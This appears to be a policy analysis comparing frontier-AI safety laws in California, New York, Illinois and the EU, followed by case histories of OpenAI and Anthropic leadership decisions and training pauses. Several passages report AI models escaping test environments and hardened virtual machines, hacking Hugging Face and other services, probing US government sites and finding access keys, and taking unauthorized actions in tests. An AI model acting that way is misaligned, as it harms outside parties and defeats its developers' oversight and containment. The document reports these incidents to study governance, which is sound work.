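*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the act in March 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, but New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. According to the law firm Davis Polk, this office will enforce some duties and the state attorney general will enforce others. The office's rules could eventually require more precision than the companies would choose for themselves.

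The Illinois General Assembly went further in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have substantially complied with the law, including its requirement that they follow their own frameworks. The auditor must describe material deviations and the reasons for them, and also assesses whether the company has given the senior people responsible for compliance enough power to do the job. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. The company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

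Latham & Watkins notes that neither California nor New York requires an audit like the one in Illinois's law. The audit could expose a gap between a company's published rules and its practice, because the auditor can compare the rules with internal records. But the auditor checks compliance and need not decide whether a release was wise. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, which gives an auditor who wants to be rehired some reason to be lenient. The law takes effect in 2027, but its framework and audit duties don't begin until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

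The EU combines a voluntary code with a binding law. Companies that sign the safety chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to write a framework for severe risks, implement it and review at least once a year whether they have followed it. Signing is one way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, which allows fines for violations. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office access to an updated framework within five business days of confirming it. The office therefore learns of changes much sooner than the state laws require companies to tell the public.

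| Question | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When do the framework duties begin? | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Must the company follow its framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has signed the code |
| What must it do after a material amendment? | Publish it with reasons within 30 days | Publish it with reasons within 30 days | Publish it with reasons within 30 days | Give it to the AI Office within five business days |
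| Can it be fined for false statements? | Yes, unless made reasonably and in good faith | Yes, with a similar exception | Yes, with the same exception | Yes, for misleading answers to regulators' requests |
| Must outsiders audit compliance every year? | No | No | Yes | No, although outside evaluators must test some models |
| What is the largest fine? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

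### Enforcement so far

Only the Californian and European rules have been in force long enough for regulators to use them, and the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. In September 2026, California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into an incident in which its models breached the AI platform Hugging Face, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

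California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit alleges OpenAI made deceptive claims about safety.

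A public nuisance claim concerns harm to the public and does not depend on what a company promised in its framework. SB 53 leaves such claims available because its duties add to those under other laws. A developer therefore can't protect itself completely by writing a weak framework.

### What a breach would cost

The largest fine in SB 53, $1 million, is small for the companies it covers. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much about every 18 hours. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, lawmakers originally planned a maximum of $10 million. New York also cut its maximum fines to a tenth of what they had been, $10 million for a developer's first violation and $30 million for any after that, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

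Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $20 billion, and its framework requires it to spend two more months on safeguards before releasing a model that would bring in $6 billion a year. Waiting would cost it $1 billion in revenue. A single maximum fine in California would be 0.1 percent of that loss, and a $3 million fine for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois would be 0.3 percent. The EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, or 60 percent.

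Revenue overstates the cost of waiting, since the company would also save on computing and might win back some customers later. If the real loss were $100 million, the state fines would still be trivial, but the European fine would outweigh the gain if the chance of paying the maximum were more than one in six. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market, which might worry a developer more than the fine.

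Neither SB 53 nor the Illinois law provides for counting each day of a framework breach as a separate violation. The Illinois General Assembly evidently could have set a daily penalty for these breaches, since it set one of $1,000 for failing to file a required disclosure statement. If courts counted each day separately anyway, sixty days of unlawful deployment could bring fines of up to $60 million in California.

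All four sets of rules impose these fines on the company, not on the executive who made the decision. In California and Illinois, only the state attorney general can seek the fines, so employees and members of the public can't sue for them. The board would decide whether a chief executive loses a bonus or a job over the violation.

A derivative suit could make the chief executive personally liable, but damages in such a suit mainly compensate the company for its losses. If the only loss were a $1 million fine, there would be little to recover and few lawyers would want the case. The threat to leaders is serious if the breach also leads to large lawsuits, lost customers or a forced withdrawal of the model, but much smaller if it only exposes outsiders to a risk.

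## Case histories of AI safety frameworks and leadership decisions

Courts have barely begun to consider AI safety frameworks, so the best evidence of whether they restrain leaders is what leaders did when a safety rule applied to them. The public record is fullest for OpenAI and Anthropic, and it starts before OpenAI had a framework.

### GPT-4 and the joint safety board

Before GPT-4 came out in March 2023, OpenAI and its main investor, Microsoft, had a joint Deployment Safety Board whose job was to approve important releases in advance. Microsoft nevertheless tried an early version of the model on some Bing users in India without that approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to The New York Times in 2024. Microsoft first denied it, then confirmed it.

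OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, may have bypassed the safety board too. In *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, the journalist Keach Hagey reports that Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found that only one had been approved. Hagey also reports that Altman later told a colleague that the company's lawyers had exempted another model, GPT-4 Turbo, from review, and that the top lawyer did not know where Altman had got that idea.

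If these accounts are right, Altman needed no waiver or amendment because the directors who could have enforced the rule believed the reviews had taken place.

Those directors could also dismiss Altman. They did so on November 17, 2023, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he came back. Many stood to make money from a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

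It is unclear whether OpenAI's board dismissed Altman to defend a safety rule. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board, attributed it to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about product safety, according to OpenAI's summary of March 2024. Toner said two months later that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. Both accounts may be true, since directors can lose trust in someone partly because he misinforms them about safety. In either case, the directors imposed the heaviest penalty available to a board, dismissal, and employees and investors got it reversed in less than a week.

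### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous rule

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, a month after Altman's return. In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity, one level below Critical. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required safeguards at that level against misbehavior by the model itself, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. The two sides disagreed about what one sentence in the framework meant. If the Midas Project was right, OpenAI had also breached SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

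OpenAI answered that the framework required these safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with the ability to work on its own over long periods, and that this model had not shown that ability. The company conceded that the wording was ambiguous but told Fortune it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

OpenAI wrote the unclear sentence and then decided what it meant when it had a product ready to launch, which is the kind of gap-filling Krawiec warned about. Its reading may well be what its staff had always intended, but nobody outside the company had to agree with it before the release. California's attorney general could seek a fine afterwards, but would have to persuade a court that OpenAI had misinterpreted its own document.

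### Astra and the pauses of summer 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires a model at the High level to have adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its Safety Advisory Group's advice on what is adequate, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

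OpenAI's leaders first faced this rule in August 2026. The month before, the company's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, which had played no part in the attack. The company halted different work at different times.

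| When | What had happened | What OpenAI halted |
|---|---|---|
| July | Its models had hacked Hugging Face | Model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access |
| August 7 | It could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level | Internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls |
| Announced August 18 | Both of the above | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run, for longer |
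| September 20 to October 1 | A research model had gained limited internet access | Training and evaluation of its most capable models |

The July halt came before the Astra finding, so it was a response to the incident. The August 7 halt appears to have resulted from the framework, because it applied only to Astra, began when OpenAI made the finding, and exempted activities that already met the new controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also reported that the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

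The broader August pause is harder to classify. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the incident and the Astra finding as reasons. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest run on hold until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended. The incident, in which other models had attacked outsiders without permission, explains that requirement for evidence better than the finding that one model was good at hacking.

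OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though it said the incident had underscored their urgency. The company had an obvious reason to prefer this account, since it makes the safeguards look planned rather than a response to an accident. Forlini writes that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level, but the framework requires safeguards at that level and a pause only if they are not ready. So the framework probably caused the restrictions on Astra, while the incident did much to widen them.

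### What holding back Astra cost

OpenAI's delay of Astra is the clearest case of leaders holding back a model at some sacrifice while a written rule applied. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested the delay may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its cyber capabilities.

The size of the sacrifice is uncertain. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Forlini reports that experts told Fortune the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Neither estimate includes the revenue OpenAI lost by releasing Astra later. The company had released the model by October 12, so the delay after the August finding lasted a little over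 two months at most.

Critics dispute whether OpenAI waited long enough. In the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) note that OpenAI released Astra two days after its chief scientist spoke of preventing a race toward AI systems that nobody can monitor. OpenAI acknowledged in its report on the model that it was harder to monitor. The framework doesn't settle this dispute, because its standard is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks, and it gives the final decision to the company's leaders.

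During the August pause, OpenAI was also rewriting the framework. Its models were reaching thresholds set in a document that mostly dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A company that rewrites a rule just as the rule starts to cost it money deserves some suspicion, and the earlier model of a leader's choices predicts this timing. But the company also had a good reason to add to the rules, because the July incident involved models still in testing, and OpenAI's monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools.

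Most of the changes OpenAI announced that month made its rules stricter. If monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, an alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Staff can therefore stop an expensive training run, apparently without first persuading an executive, but the rule gives them no say in whether the company should train the model at all.

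### A pause that came before its rule

The pause in September had a simpler cause. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, attributes it to a research model that had gained limited internet access, and dates its start to September 20. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites in unexpected ways*, reported that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing unexpected behavior by its agents on federal websites. In one case, agents had found keys for accessing Department of Education data, although they gathered only public information. By OpenAI's account, the pause began about five days before the public heard of it.

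OpenAI wrote the relevant rule afterwards. On September 28, while training was still on hold, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, rigorous arguments of the kind used in aviation, as an "aspirational north star" and said the company was still working on a framework for them. By November, OpenAI required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release. In the 1970s, companies similarly wrote codes of conduct after the bribery scandals.

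A model that escapes from a test environment can also expose the company that built it to lawsuits, investigations and embarrassment, and it may damage the company's own systems. The leaders therefore had selfish reasons to stop, as they would if an employee were stealing. The danger was also quite concrete. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models attack its defenses, and how they escaped from hardened virtual machines (software that imitates a separate computer to contain a program) and found new routes to the internet.

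Nobody outside the company appears to have ordered either pause. According to Condon, President Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, which left that judgment to its leaders.

### The Preparedness team

A safety framework depends on people who test models and are willing to report bad news. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, saying that the team still exists. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, explains that the two sides agree on much of what happened. Responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity now belongs to separate senior staff, who OpenAI says all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.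 The Financial Times had objected that no single team still had an overall view of the risks.

Several senior people had also left. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the departures of the head of safety systems, the head of ethics and the former head of mission alignment. Sandhini Agarwal, who had once chaired the Safety Advisory Group, left in July. OpenAI was then preparing to go public, and investors might favor speed.

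Leaders can weaken a rule without amending it by moving or losing the people who apply it. The reorganization did not have that effect in the one case outsiders can check. About a week after the reported breakup, OpenAI's staff and outside experts still judged that Astra might be at the Critical level, and the leaders acted on that judgment. A less obvious finding might have been handled worse after the reorganization, but there is no public evidence of one.

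### Three dismissed researchers

OpenAI enforced its ordinary rules against safety staff that autumn. In late September, its president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised, among other things, to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Two days later, according to Koch, the company dismissed three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been a point of contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face incident.

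OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They replied that they did not believe they had ever gone beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. Jasmine Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email because of a technical error by the company, and had reported it within minutes. Mikita Balesni had been working with executives and directors on an agreement among AI companies to keep models' reasoning understandable. He said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organizations.

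Koch concludes that OpenAI polices its safety staff but not itself. That fits the older pattern in which companies enforce their codes most readily when they are the injured party, as they are when confidential information leaks. The case is weak evidence, though, because Koch and the co-authors help AI whistleblowers and their article openly argues against self-regulation. OpenAI also has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers leaked secrets or did what the company had asked them to do.

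Whatever the truth about the dismissals, they may affect how well the framework restrains leaders. If an evaluator asks whether executives rejected a warning about a model, a researcher who fears being fired for a full answer may give only the official account. A confidentiality rule for employees can thus reduce the chance that anyone catches a leader breaking a safety rule.

### Anthropic's small lapses and its large amendment

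Anthropic's first recorded breaches were minor, and the company reported them itself. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished some tests three days late, had been unclear about where to record changes to some provisional tests, and might have gotten slightly better performance from its models in some tests by using standard techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or make several attempts. The last lapse is the most serious, because a test that underestimates a model can make it seem further from a threshold than it is. Anthropic judged that all three posed minimal risk.

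These disclosures suggest that somebody was checking, and many codes of conduct offer no such evidence. But admitting to a three-day delay does a company almost no harm. Anthropic's original commitment to pause was a harder test, because keeping it might have meant losing its place in the industry. In February 2026, version 3.0 of its policy replaced that commitment, which GovAI had described, with narrower, conditional commitments to delay.

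Anthropic did not mention a pause in its announcement. It described a "structural challenge" with three parts: tests often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a company could hardly meet the highest requirements alone. On the last point, Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. In 2023, Anthropic had hoped that governments would be helping by the time models became that dangerous.

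Anthropic had left the safeguards for its higher levels largely undefined, so instead of amending the policy, it could have defined them in ways that made compliance easy and claimed to have kept its promise. It considered this and rejected it as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It deserves some credit for that, because amending the policy openly exposes leaders to criticism that a lenient definition would have avoided.

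### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, defended the changes in a post on LessWrong. He argued that the policy had always allowed revision and warned that Anthropic might loosen key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the widespread impression that it had irrevocably bound itself. He also thought that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work, and that plans and public risk reports would do more good.

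Critics called the change a broken promise. Mowshowitz, the commentator who later analyzed Anthropic's prospectus, treated it as a matter of trust. The central objection is that a promise to pause is useful only if it holds when rivals keep going, since no promise would be needed if every company would stop together. Competition and slow governments were easy to foresee in 2023, so they are poor grounds for abandoning a promise meant to withstand them.

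The disagreement is largely about what Anthropic had promised. An engineer might have turned down a better-paid job in 2024 because Anthropic had said it would pause if it could not make its models safe. Karnofsky could point to the clause that allowed revisions. The engineer could fairly answer that companies don't promote a safety policy by citing its amendment clause, and that Anthropic had benefited from the impression it gave. Karnofsky seems right that the text allowed revisions, but the critics also seem right that people reasonably relied on the statement about pausing.

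Karnofsky's argument about distortion is stronger than it may sound. If a company must stop whenever it cannot show that a model is safe, its staff are under great pressure to conclude that it is. A softer rule might therefore produce more honest risk assessments. But the same argument could justify loosening any strict rule, and Anthropic's record before 2026 only partly supports it. When the company could not tell whether its models had crossed the earlier thresholds, it applied the stricter safeguards.

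Very few people could have prevented the amendment, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust had no veto over changes to the policy. Anthropic later sold shares to the public, so investors evidently tolerated any damage to its reputation. But a promise to give up revenue was never aimed mainly at investors, and the loss of trust among researchers and policymakers is harder to measure.

### Pausing without a promise to pause

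Anthropic's leaders faced the question of whether to stop within months of giving up their commitment. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require one. But Anthropic's models had also broken into real systems during tests. Two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had paused some of its work after its incidents and had resumed most of it under new safeguards.

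Anthropic's incidents involved models deliberately run without their normal cyber safeguards. In one case, an outside evaluator's test environment mistakenly allowed internet access. The UK AI Security Institute separately reported that the model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in a test that intentionally gave it internet access.

Anthropic and OpenAI make a rough natural comparison. OpenAI had a rule requiring safeguards during the development of a Critical model, while Anthropic had recently withdrawn its general promise to pause. Both stopped some work in the same summer after their models attacked outsiders, so the incidents alone were apparently enough to cause a partial pause. OpenAI's pause was broader, which may reflect its framework, its more serious incident or its more public announcement.

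Anthropic's November pause on releasing new models, which its policy did not require, supports the same conclusion. Leaders can evidently restrain themselves without a binding rule, but if they later change their minds, employees or customers have no commitment to cite against them.

### Decisions that leave no public record

These cases come from two companies over about four years, and most became public because something had gone wrong or someone had fallen out with the leadership. Toner lost a board seat in the dispute she described, and Karnofsky was defending his own work. The companies' announcements are useful for dates and technical details but are poor evidence of motive, because companies prefer to present their decisions as prudent rather than alarmed.

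When a safety framework restrains a company's leaders, there may be little public evidence of it. Suppose a research team proposes a training run, the head of safety points out that the framework would require two months of security work first, and the chief executive chooses a smaller run instead. The framework has changed a strategic decision, but the company has nothing to announce and may not want competitors to learn of its plans. Outsiders cannot distinguish this company from one whose leaders never wanted the larger run.

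Failures can also stay hidden. Koch writes that OpenAI disclosed the July attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and that it kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Altman responded that the company had not been as fast as it would have liked. Internal records of how often safety staff recommended a delay, and how leaders responded, would be better evidence. OpenAI should have such records because its rules let leaders accept or reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, but it has no general duty to publish them.

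### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines promises that 16 companies made to the US government, most of them in 2023. Because it covers many companies, it depends less on a few dramatic episodes and partisan witnesses than a case history of one company does. The eight commitments included testing models before release, protecting model weights, labeling AI-generated content and reporting on safety. Companies faced no penalties for breaking them, and the government set up no system to check compliance.

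The commitments were too vague to score directly, so Wang and colleagues divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators covering cybersecurity practices, detection of insider threats and limits on which staff have access. A company scored one point on an indicator if its own public documents showed it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise. Wang and colleagues used only material available by the end of 2024 and excluded leaks and news reports.

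The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple, which joined about a year after the first companies, scored lowest, at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for advanced AI developers, took the top six places. Companies scored worst on the commitment to protect model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven companies scored zero on it, all except Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

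A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence, and a firm may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its weights. Some of the companies also did little model development, so the promise hardly applied to them. A high score may reflect work a company was already doing rather than any effect of the promise. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise promises, suited to each company's business, and public reports on what the company did to keep them.

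The scores also provide little information about leaders. Most of the indicators cover work that executives can delegate and pay for without changing their plans, such as running a contest for people who find security flaws or supporting training for workers. OpenAI earned its top score in a study period that began in 2023, the year its directors dismissed Altman and lost their seats. None of the 30 indicators covers whether a company ever delayed or abandoned a model because of its test results.
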